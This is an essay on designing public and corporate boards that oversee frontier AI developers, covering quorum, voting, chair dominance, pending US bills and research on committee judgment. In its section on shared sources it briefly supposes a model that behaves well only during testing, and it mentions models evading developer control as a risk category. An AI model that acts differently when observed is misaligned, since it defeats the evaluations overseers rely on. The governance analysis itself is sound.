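# Boards that oversee frontier AI developers: membership, quorum, voting and the powers of the chair

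## Boards and single officers in charge of frontier AI oversight

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Oversight of such a company means that someone other than a model's builders can examine the model, attach conditions to it and, under some arrangements, block its release. The overseer can be a single official or a board of several members who decide by vote. The US government uses both forms for hazardous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, while a single administrator heads the Environmental Protection Agency.

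The United States has not yet chosen between a board and a single officer to oversee frontier AI. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but no law yet requires that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risks. ARI notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration nonetheless in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme, and no statute specifies who decides, by what vote, or whom they must hear first.

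Most of the bills on frontier AI oversight now before Congress would put one officer in charge. The alternative is a board, but a board can delegate so much work to its chair that it operates much like a single officer. The main question about such boards is how much they can delegate before they lose the benefit of having several experts. The answer depends on seemingly minor rules about membership, quorum, voting and the chair's powers.

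### One release decision, five members

Suppose a law forbids developers to release a new frontier model until a five-member public board approves it, and a developer has filed its test results. One of the five members is the chair, who presides and, on many boards, also runs the staff and sets the agenda.

The law sets a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, and a voting threshold, the number of votes needed to adopt a decision. Suppose a five-member board has a quorum of three. If the threshold is a majority of those taking part and only three members attend, two members can approve a model's release. If the law requires three votes regardless of attendance, two are not enough. When four members attend, the vote may split evenly, and the motion then fails unless the chair has a casting vote, which is an extra or deciding vote for ties.

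When a board's vote is tied, the motion fails. This keeps the model off the market if the law requires the board's approval, but allows its release if the law lets the developer go ahead unless the board objects.

Suppose the developer also files forty small updates a year. The members do not want to meet forty times, so they vote to let the chair approve changes to any model they have already cleared. This is delegation, the transfer of a board's power to decide to one member, a committee or staff. The members might keep a call-up right, which lets one or more of them bring a delegated case before the whole board, or they might require ratification, a later vote that confirms the chair's decision. If they do neither, the board becomes a single-headed agency for those updates, meaning a public body whose powers belong to one officer. Even without delegation, a chair with agenda control, the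 power to decide what the board votes on and when, can keep a contested model off the agenda until it is too late to object.

### Public and corporate bodies, advice and the power to stop

A public oversight body gets its powers from a statute and can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, while a body inside a company gets its powers from the company's charter or directors and can bind only that company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the usual model for a public body, and California's bills SB 1047 and SB 813 proposed state boards for AI. The main examples inside companies are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

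An oversight body may have the power to stop a release or only to comment on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models for the federal government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace.

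An AI oversight board or commission can have excellent members and fair procedures but no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) calls on Congress to set up a bipartisan commission quickly, and cites as precedents the bodies that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such a commission would draft solutions for others to enact, not rule on individual models. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from Rep. Morgan Luttrell, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to ExecutiveGov, in *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, this board would need a majority vote even to open an investigation and would have no power to regulate or enforce.

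### Sunstein's commission of five

Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission*, published on 11 September 2026 as a list of sixteen short notes, makes the plainest proposal for a federal board with real powers. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wants Congress to create an AI Regulatory Commission with several members and a chair. He thinks five is a good number.

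His two reasons are that a body of several members is more deliberative and that it brings in more perspectives "at the highest levels". The last phrase is important to the argument because any agency can hire biologists, security engineers and lawyers, but a board also gives votes to people with different views.

Sunstein treats the number of members and their independence as separate choices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began as an independent agency with several members, and the Environmental Protection Agency as an executive agency with one head, but Congress could combine these features differently. He sees a good argument for independence, because it would reduce political pressure. But given the Supreme Court's recent treatment of independent agencies, he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress still has the constitutional authority to grant it. As a fallback,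 he suggests that the President might publicly agree to dismiss members only for stated causes (known as "for cause" protection). He concedes that no court could enforce that promise. The case for five members may therefore have to be made without assuming the protection from political pressure that such boards usually have.

His commission would investigate, require periodic disclosures from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties. It would also have explicit authority to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure about licensing. If Congress left it out, the commission would not routinely vote on releases, and most of its influence would come from rules and penalties. He does not specify a quorum, a voting threshold or how the chair and the other four members would divide the work. These omissions are understandable in a blog post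 he calls preliminary and incomplete, but they matter because a commission of five whose chair controls the staff and the calendar could satisfy all sixteen of his points.

### The FRONTIER Act's single officer

The leading bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that one person nearly all the routine decisions. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue both rules on what counts as a substantial change to a model and minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, which start at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

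The Under Secretary would license independent verification organizations, not models. These private bodies would assess the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. To license one, the Under Secretary must find that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so one person would have to weigh unlike things under great uncertainty. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences but would not vote. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the separate power to suspend a model by emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

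A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the July text provides little for such an important post, which it creates in a single line among the definitions. The Secretary of Commerce alone appoints the officer, whereas the President nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The bill has no section establishing the office, no authorization of funds and no special hiring authority. The critic traces the oddity to an earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, in which the director of CAISI held most of these duties. LawAI, a legal research institute, records that the June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The July text dropped that authorization but still puts a single officer in charge.

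Trahan has since revised the bill, and on 19 November 2026 she released an updated section-by-section summary, according to Targeted News Service. The full text had still not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would override only those state AI laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. These changes would still leave a single officer in charge rather than a board. So would adding Senate confirmation, which the LessWrong critic noticed was missing. Senators could test the officer's competence and loyalties once, in public, but the officer would still make the later decisions alone. According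 to the same Politico report, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Her party won both chambers in the November elections, so her version may matter more than the July text when the new Congress meets in January.

### What the other proposals choose

On the same day in November, another bipartisan group announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, and create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The announcement doesn't name a board or an officer to hold the emergency authority. Rep. Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, said they were still seeking advice on the text, so its provisions may change.

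Most of the other proposals give oversight to an existing department. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue shutdown orders through the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have Commerce write the rules and the National Security Agency review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that a developer could deploy its model if the government didn't finish in time. Sen. Maria Cantwell's October framework assigns the standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according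 to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Two proposals would require approval from a judge or Congress for some decisions. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The judge would provide a second opinion from outside the agency, whereas a board provides several opinions within it. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new Charter Authority, advised by a council of state attorneys general, would handle smaller companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal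 Charters for AI Companies* (2026) does not identify who would head the Authority.

Drafters may be choosing single officers without much thought about the number, because they are giving oversight to existing departments that have staff, laboratories and budgets, and each department has one head. A 2025 bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put testing in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai* cited the department's supercomputers and national security research experience as the attraction, and predicted scrutiny of the decision to choose the department over "a new independent commission".

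### The case for one officer and the case for several

Speed is the most obvious reason to prefer one officer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A board facing the same referral would have to assemble a quorum and agree on the wording. But few of a regulator's decisions are this urgent. The same bill allows 180 days for its main rules and provides for a review of the coverage thresholds only every two years, which gives a five-member board ample time to deliberate. A board can also delegate emergency orders to its chair and decide other matters itself. And where unfinished testing causes the delay, as the Institute for Security and Technology fears may happen at CAISI, one officer would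 be no faster than a board, since both would have to wait for the same staff.

One officer also gives the public one person to hold responsible. If a regulator clears a model and the model does serious harm, Congress knows whom to summon. Members of a board can each attribute the decision to the majority. Recorded votes and written dissents largely answer this objection, because they show who wanted what and why. Having a single officer also may not make responsibility clear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would write the rules, private organizations would assess the developers, the Secretary would issue emergency orders and the Attorney General would pursue penalties, so after an accident each could plausibly blame another.

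Unlike a single officer, a board can deadlock, for example when a five-member board has a vacant seat and splits evenly. An odd number of seats makes ties less likely, and a casting vote resolves them but gives the chair more power. However, a board with one vacancy can still decide cases with its four remaining members, whereas an agency led by one person has no decision-maker after that person leaves until someone fills in. Deadlock is less worrying where the law requires approval before release, because a tie keeps the model from being released. Under a rule like the one in the American AI Security Act, which allows release if the government doesn't finish on time, deadlock favours the developer.

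Sunstein's argument from deliberation favors a board, because a commissioner who needs two more votes must give reasons that colleagues can test, and may lose the vote if the reasons are weak. Defenders of the single officer can answer that a sensible official consults widely, and that the FRONTIER Act provides expert panels for the purpose. But the Under Secretary may reject a panel's advice, while a chair cannot override a vote lost to three colleagues. The board loses this advantage if the colleagues routinely defer to the chair.

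Breadth of knowledge matters more for AI than for many industries. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as models that commit serious crimes without human oversight or evade their developer's control. Neither one person nor a board of five is expert in all of these areas, and a President could fill all five seats with lawyers. Staff can supply much of the missing expertise to either a board or a single officer, so the value of a board's breadth depends on the rules for who may sit on it.

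The last argument for several members concerns capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates or some other outside interest. Someone who wants to sway a five-member board must win over three people, rather than the one who heads a single-officer agency. This concern has already arisen at the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats, in a dispute over exports of AI chips to China, have opened a probe into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions. The probe alone does not show that they did, but under the July text the Commerce Secretary would both pick the Under Secretary and sign the emergency orders.

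Having several members does not by itself protect a board from outside pressure, however, and the same roundup contains a counterexample. Nvidia's directors announced on 17 November that they did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. By 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed them, they had reinstated him. Regulators may behave differently from one corporate board under unusual strain, but this whole board yielded within a week to pressure from one source. Commissioners whom a President can dismiss at will would face pressure from that source every day. The claim that an outside interest must win over three commissioners rather than a single officer also assumes that all five members decide. Where the chair runs the staff, sets the agenda and settles most cases by delegation, the outside interest needs to win over only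 the chair.

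## What pooled judgment adds and what a dominant chair takes away

Even a chair who could not be swayed by outside interests would make honest mistakes. The other four members of a board are useful because they make different mistakes, so those who are right can outvote those who are wrong. How often that happens depends on how able the members are and how independently they think. The mathematics of voting gives rough estimates of both effects, and economists and psychologists have observed real groups making decisions with and without a leader.

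### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose that N people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct answer with probability p, independently of the others, and m votes make a majority. The probability that the majority is right is then

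$$P=\sum_{k=m}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

The letters N, m and p follow 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022). Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly k members are right. The powers of p and 1 − p give the chance that a particular set of k members is right and the rest are wrong, such as the first three being right and the last two wrong. The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of k members.

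Suppose the five members of a board judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², since there are ten ways to have three right and two wrong), exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a chair deciding alone. Over a hundred decisions, the chair would make 30 mistakes and the board about 16. A board of three would make about 22 and a board of seven about 13, so most of the benefit comes from the first few colleagues.

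Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority in an odd-numbered group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the idea of an infallible crowd untenable and attributes it to the theorem's assumptions. The entry uses weaker assumptions to defend the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

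When voters are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Five members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. Someone who is right most of the time overall can still be wrong most of the time about one kind of case. Suppose that one model in twenty is dangerous, and that each of the five members clears 95% of the safe models but recognises only 40% of the dangerous ones. Each member is right about 92% of the time. Majority voting raises the board's overall accuracy to 96%, but lowers the share of dangerous models it catches from 40% to 32%. A safety board could therefore be right more often than any of its members and still be worse than each of them at its most important task, catching dangerous models, unless its voting threshold let a minority stop a release.

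### How a shared signal or a leading chair weakens the vote

Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops members from influencing each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the votes will still be correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence and methods. If a laboratory test makes a dangerous model look safe, it misleads everyone who relies on it.

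Suppose that in half of all cases the five members follow one shared signal, which is right 70% of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently. The board is right 70% of the time in the first half and 83.7% in the second, or 76.8% overall. Its advantage over a lone chair falls from 13.7 percentage points to 6.8, although no member is individually less accurate. If the members followed the signal in every case, the board would be right 70% of the time, no more often than a lone chair.

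The shared signal can be the chair's opinion. If the chair opens a meeting by saying that a model is safe enough to release, a colleague who read the test results differently has reason to doubt herself, because she knows the chair is as good a judge as she is. If she then votes with the chair, her vote no longer reflects her own evidence. The next member has more reason to go along, because two opinions seem to outweigh his one, even though the second only copied the first. If the other two members follow as well, everyone has behaved sensibly, but the five votes contain little more information than the chair's alone.

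A standard model of this process, which the encyclopedia credits to Boland and colleagues, has an "opinion leader" whose judgment each other member copies with some probability. Suppose that each of the four colleagues independently copies the chair half the time and otherwise judges alone. The board's accuracy is then 73.0%, lower than the 76.8% above, even though each member follows someone else half the time in both cases. The chair needs only two more votes for a majority, and at least two colleagues will copy the chair in 11 cases out of 16. In those cases the chair's judgment alone decides the outcome. A board can therefore lose more than three quarters of its advantage even if no member always agrees with the chair.

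Members should still talk to each other. Discussion makes their judgments more alike, but it usually also makes them more accurate, because each member learns what the others know. If discussion raised every member's accuracy from 70% to 85%, it would be worthwhile even if all five ended up with the same opinion, because a majority vote of five independent members at 70% is right only 83.7% of the time. But if the chair speaks first, members may come to agree before they have learned anything from one another.

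### What follows if the chair is the best judge

In these examples, the chair's judgment is no better than anyone else's, which is unfair to people who favour a strong chair. They would choose an outstanding person for the post and want that person's judgment to count for more.

Suppose the chair is right 80% of the time and each of the four other members is right 65% of the time, all independently. A simple majority of the five is then right 81.1% of the time, so adding four members improves on the chair alone by about one percentage point. If the chair were right more than about 82% of the time, a simple majority would do worse than the chair alone, because the weaker members would too often outvote the chair when the chair was right.

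A board can do better by weighting votes according to skill. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982, in a paper that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* lists among its references. When votes are independent and both kinds of error are equally serious, each vote should have a weight of

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is again the member's chance of being right. Here the chair's weight is 1.39 and each colleague's is 0.62. The chair and one colleague together (2.01) outweigh the other three (1.86), but all four colleagues together (2.48) outweigh the chair. In practice, the chair's view should prevail unless everyone else opposes it. This rule gives the right answer 82.4% of the time.

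Advocates of a strong chair are right that equal votes can waste an exceptional chair's ability. In this example, the chair nearly always wins under the most accurate rule, but the other four members can veto the chair's choice when they all oppose it. With colleagues this accurate, the chair would have to be right more than 92% of the time before the board should ignore their unanimous opposition.

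The benefit of extra weight also depends on judging the chair's skill correctly. If the board adopts the same rule and the chair turns out to be right only 65% of the time, like the other members, the board will be right 70.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% under a simple majority of the same five people. That is a loss of about six points, against a gain of just over one if the chair is exceptional. If these are the only two possibilities, the board should adopt the rule only if it is more than 80% sure that the chair is exceptional.

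The best judge of one question may be a poor judge of the next. Suppose a case turns on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the board's one biologist would be right 90% of the time, while each of the other four members, including the chair, would be right 55% of the time. A simple majority would be right 72% of the time, which is better than the chair alone but worse than following the biologist. The next case might concern cyberattacks, and then the security engineer should have the most influence. The mathematics of weighting thus supports deferring to whichever member knows the subject, and that member will often not be the chair.

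### Five students and a simulated economy

Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left him thinking that committees were slow. Back at Princeton, he and John Morgan tested this belief in two experiments in which students made the same kind of decision alone and in groups of five. They reported the experiments in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005.

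In one experiment, the students drew balls from an electronic urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and they had to guess which. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for every draw they delayed after the change. In the other experiment, they set interest rates in a small simulated economy for twenty periods, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. A hidden shock hit the economy during the first ten periods, and the students had to detect it despite random noise and respond.

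Each experiment had twenty groups. In the urn game the groups averaged 86.8 points out of 100 and individuals 83.7. In the monetary game the averages were 88.3 and 85.3. The groups' first interest rate change went in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for people playing alone. The groups also needed no more data than individuals before they acted. Blinder and Morgan measured delay in draws or simulated quarters and did not time the sessions, but they were quite certain that the groups took longer by the clock. The result is therefore more reassuring about boards that wait for evidence before acting than about boards that must act within hours.

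Groups did better than individuals, but by much less than Condorcet's formula would predict. Individuals moved interest rates in the right direction 84.3% of the time. Five independent voters of that quality would produce a correct majority about 97% of the time, but the groups were right 90.5% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the students varied in ability and talked instead of casting separate votes. Still, one would expect a smaller gain from people who look at the same screen and hear each other's opinions. Half of the group rounds required unanimity and half only a majority, which made almost no difference to the scores. In the urn game, once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately.

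In *Committees Versus Individuals*, the Bank of England economists Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) ran a similar game with 170 students from the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. They found a much larger gap, with committees averaging 68 and individuals 41. Part of the gap came from practice, because the students began the game badly. They averaged 51 in the last four rounds, when they played alone again after their time on a committee, and this is a fairer comparison with the committees' 68.

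These committees had no chair. Each student entered a vote at a separate computer, and the program adopted the median of the five votes. Taking the median removes the effect of one or two bad players, which accounted for part of the improvement. The rest seems to have come from members learning from each other's votes. The committees scored slightly higher than the best individual in each group, 68 to 65, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. When the researchers instead identified the best player from the last four rounds, the committee no longer had an advantage over that person, though it still beat everyone else.

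Committees were allowed to discuss their decisions in half of the rounds. They scored 67 with discussion and 69 without it, a difference too small to mean much. Lombardelli and her colleagues doubted that this would hold for real policy, where members have more to tell each other. The result still suggests that much of a board's value can come from adding up separate judgments, which is also the part a dominant chair most easily removes. The researchers saw a hint of this while testing the game. When a committee shared one computer, its decisions leaned towards those of the "chairperson" who entered the votes. The researchers then made everyone vote at a separate machine.

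### Groups with and without a leader

Blinder and Morgan (2008) later tested leadership directly in *Leadership in Groups*. They had 252 Berkeley students play the monetary game in groups of four or eight, after each student had played twelve rounds alone. In about half of the groups, the student with the highest solo score became the leader, who controlled the mouse, announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double the points. The leaders had scored an average of 10.8 points more than their colleagues when playing alone.

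| Group | Average score playing alone | Average score as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, no leader | 78.4 | 87.1 |
| Four members, leader | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| Eight members, no leader | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Eight members, leader | 78.2 | 88.4 |

Leaders made no measurable difference. The four-member groups with leaders scored lower than those without, but by chance they had weaker players. After adjusting for ability, Blinder and Morgan estimated that having a leader lowered a group's score by 0.16 points, well within the margin of error. Leaders did not make the groups faster either. In the sessions with leaders, the members' average ability predicted the group's score much better than the leader's own ability did. On this evidence, a government would be making a mistake if it put all its effort into finding a brilliant chair and filled the other seats carelessly.

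The leaders in this experiment had little power, ties were rare, and no leader could act without the group. The experiment therefore shows that a chair with modest powers neither helps nor harms, but not what happens when a chair controls the staff or decides cases alone. Blinder and Morgan add that ninety minutes gave the leaders no time to earn respect, and that the students faced no crisis and had no reason to disagree about goals. They suggest that a committee whose leader is only slightly more important than the other members may work as well as one with a prominent leader.

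### Facts that only one member knows

In the monetary games everyone saw the same data, but members of an expert board are supposed to bring different knowledge. A meeting is useful only if they share it. Garold Stasser and William Titus examined whether people in groups do.

Suppose three people are choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so a fully informed person would choose A. Everyone knows all four facts for B, but each person knows only three of the facts for A, one shared by all and two known to nobody else. Each person therefore arrives at the meeting in favour of B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the better choice appears only when the members put their facts together.

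Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities and the others had four each. In some groups every student read the full descriptions, and 83% of those groups chose A, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In the other groups each student learned of only two of A's eight, although the four students together knew them all. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussions indicated that talking had mostly preserved the students' one-sided impressions of the candidates.

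Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. If each member of a five-person board has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time, compared with 30% for something only one member knows, such as the biologist's worry about a model.

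The experiment had no chairs, so it doesn't show that a dominant chair makes the problem worse, but there are reasons to expect it. A chair who announces a preference gives the other members an early consensus to support, and one who controls the time can end the discussion before the biologist speaks. A chair can also help, by asking each member what she knows that nobody has mentioned. Blinder and Morgan, reviewing earlier work by psychologists, found that a leader's success may depend more on drawing out frank opinions than on intelligence. Lombardelli and colleagues cite experiments by Hall in which the groups that did best on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start.

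Hidden profiles also show how a board can fail even when no one dominates it. A single officer who interviewed five experts separately and wrote down what each said could collect more of the relevant facts than a badly run board of the same five people. The board's advantage is that its members can insist on being heard, but this helps little if they never learn that they hold facts the others lack.

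### How much one chair has counted at the Federal Reserve

Economists have studied the Federal Open Market Committee, whose members, unlike students in a laboratory, have careers and reputations to protect. The committee sets US interest rates by vote and keeps transcripts of its meetings. Its chair has usually been powerful. Blinder calls the committee under Alan Greenspan "autocratically collegial", meaning that the chair came close to dictating decisions that the members then adopted together. At the Bank of England, Governor Mervyn King let his colleagues outvote him, partly to show that every vote counted.

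Blinder and Morgan report an estimate by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea that the views of Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted for about as much as those of all the other committee members combined. In the example of skill-weighted votes, a chair would need to be right 92% of the time to deserve as much weight as four colleagues who are each right 65% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an interest rate isn't a yes-or-no question and committee members' errors are not independent. But few people would claim that level of accuracy for Burns, whose years in office included some of the highest inflation of the century.

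Other researchers see chairs as more restrained. A chair who never loses a vote may be imposing his views or may be careful to propose only what the others will accept, and the voting record looks the same either way. *The Role of the Chairman*, a 2008 article on monetary committees, describes the Federal Reserve's chair as doing the second, putting forward only proposals that can win a clear majority because an open defeat could damage the credibility of both the chair and the committee.

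Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, modeled four ways a committee might decide. In the first, the chair is a dictator. In the second, the chair controls the agenda but still needs votes. The third requires a large majority for any change, and the fourth follows the median member. Each model predicts a different pattern of interest rates, which economists can compare with what the committee did. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, studied the transcripts and found that the committee always adopted the chair's proposal, with little dissent, but that a model in which the chair has to take account of the other members fitted the evidence better than the dictator model. They conclude that no chair, whatever his personality or reputation, can move far from the median view.

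These findings are less contradictory than they look, because a chair can have as much influence as all the other members together and still be unable to ignore them. The median is also an imperfect measure, because a persuasive chair can move it. If several members adopt the chair's opinion before stating their views, the chair will be close to the median even though the committee has stopped thinking independently.

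The need to win a vote on each rate decision restrains the Federal Reserve's chair. If the same chair could set rates between meetings without having to hold a vote afterwards, they would have much less reason to consider the median member's view. The evidence from the Federal Reserve is therefore encouraging about strong chairs who must still win a majority, but it has little bearing on chairs to whom the board has delegated the decision.

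*Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) shows in a theoretical model that overconfident members and a chair who controls the agenda are enough to explain why committees often disagree while their chairs almost never lose. How much control the chair should have depends on how overconfident the members are, so some power for the chair can be useful. But in the same model, central bank staff give better advice in a flat organisation than in a hierarchical one. If that applies to an AI regulator, a dominant chair could mean worse evidence as well as fewer people judging it.

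### From interest rates to AI risk

Whether it sets interest rates or judges AI models, a small group with expert staff must decide when uncertain evidence justifies action, and waiting for better evidence carries risks. The urn game is reasonably similar to the task of a regulator who tries to tell from incoming incident reports whether something has changed.

Feedback is the biggest difference. The students saw the result of every interest rate decision within a period or two, and central bankers regularly get new figures on prices and jobs. An AI board that clears a model may learn about ordinary faults fairly soon, but catastrophes are rare. If every release carried a 2% risk of disaster, a board that approved ten of them without reading the files would still have an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If the board blocked a model, it would never find out whether the model was dangerous.

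Poor feedback limits what a board can gain from pooling its members' judgments, since members who never learn that they were wrong can't improve as the London students did. Poor feedback does even more damage to the case for giving the chair's vote extra weight. Blinder and Morgan could pick their leaders using twelve rounds of scores. Nobody has comparable scores for people who predict catastrophic risks from AI, so a President or a company would have to choose a chair by reputation, seniority or confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any stand-in for competence may mislead. When a board's designers can't tell which member is the 80% judge, roughly equal votes are safer, because the loss from trusting the wrong person is several times the gain from trusting the right one.

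Shared sources are a problem for any board, whether or not it has a strong chair. Five commissioners who oversee frontier AI would probably read the same test results, often supplied by the developer, and draw on the same small body of research. If a model behaved well only during testing, all five would misjudge it. In such cases the board's judgment can be no better than its evidence, and more members would only add interpretations of the same facts. Commissioning separate tests by different methods would help more than adding seats. Shared sources also limit how much a dominant chair can worsen the board's decisions. If the members would all have followed the same misleading report in half of the cases anyway, leaving everything to the chair loses the board at most 6.8 points, compared with 13.7 if the members were fully independent. It therefore matters how similar AI experts' errors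 are, but we cannot learn this from the studies of students and central bankers.

The students also all wanted the same thing, since they earned money from the same score, but commissioners will not agree so completely about what they want. Two people who accept every fact about a model could still disagree about whether it passes the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. Condorcet's theorem applies only where one answer is correct. Some philosophers think value judgments can be correct in that sense and others doubt it, but a board would have no way to check.

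Groups may also be less likely to overlook facts known to only one member when they believe that their task has a demonstrably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* reports an experiment on this idea, in which students were given a murder mystery and only some were told that the clues were enough to solve it. A board weighing a model's benefits against an uncertain catastrophe will rarely believe that its decision has a demonstrably correct answer, but it could separate out the parts that come closer to having one. For example, whether a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen is a question of fact, and it is worth getting five separate opinions on it before anyone hears the chair's. Whether that help is an acceptable risk also depends on values, so the case for having several people decide must rest on the values they represent as much as on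 their accuracy.

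## Who sits on the board, who appoints them and who can remove them

A board has only the knowledge and values that its members bring. The law that creates it shapes both by fixing the number of seats, reserving some for particular kinds of people and specifying who appoints members. The law's rules on terms and removal determine whom members must please to keep their seats. Two California bills set out such rules for AI boards, but neither board was created.

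### The nine seats of SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

| Seat | Members | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community (people who publish software for anyone to use and change) | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| AI industry | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
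| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in AI safety | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | 1 | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Academics with expertise in AI | 2 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| No stated qualification | 2 | Senate Rules Committee |

The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds that determined which models the law covered, set binding audit requirements and issued guidance on preventing catastrophic harm, but none of these could have taken effect without the board's approval. The board could not have written its own rules or stopped a model's release, and the power to sue developers would have belonged to the Attorney General. If the board had rejected the agency's first update to the thresholds,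 the original ones would have stayed in force, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

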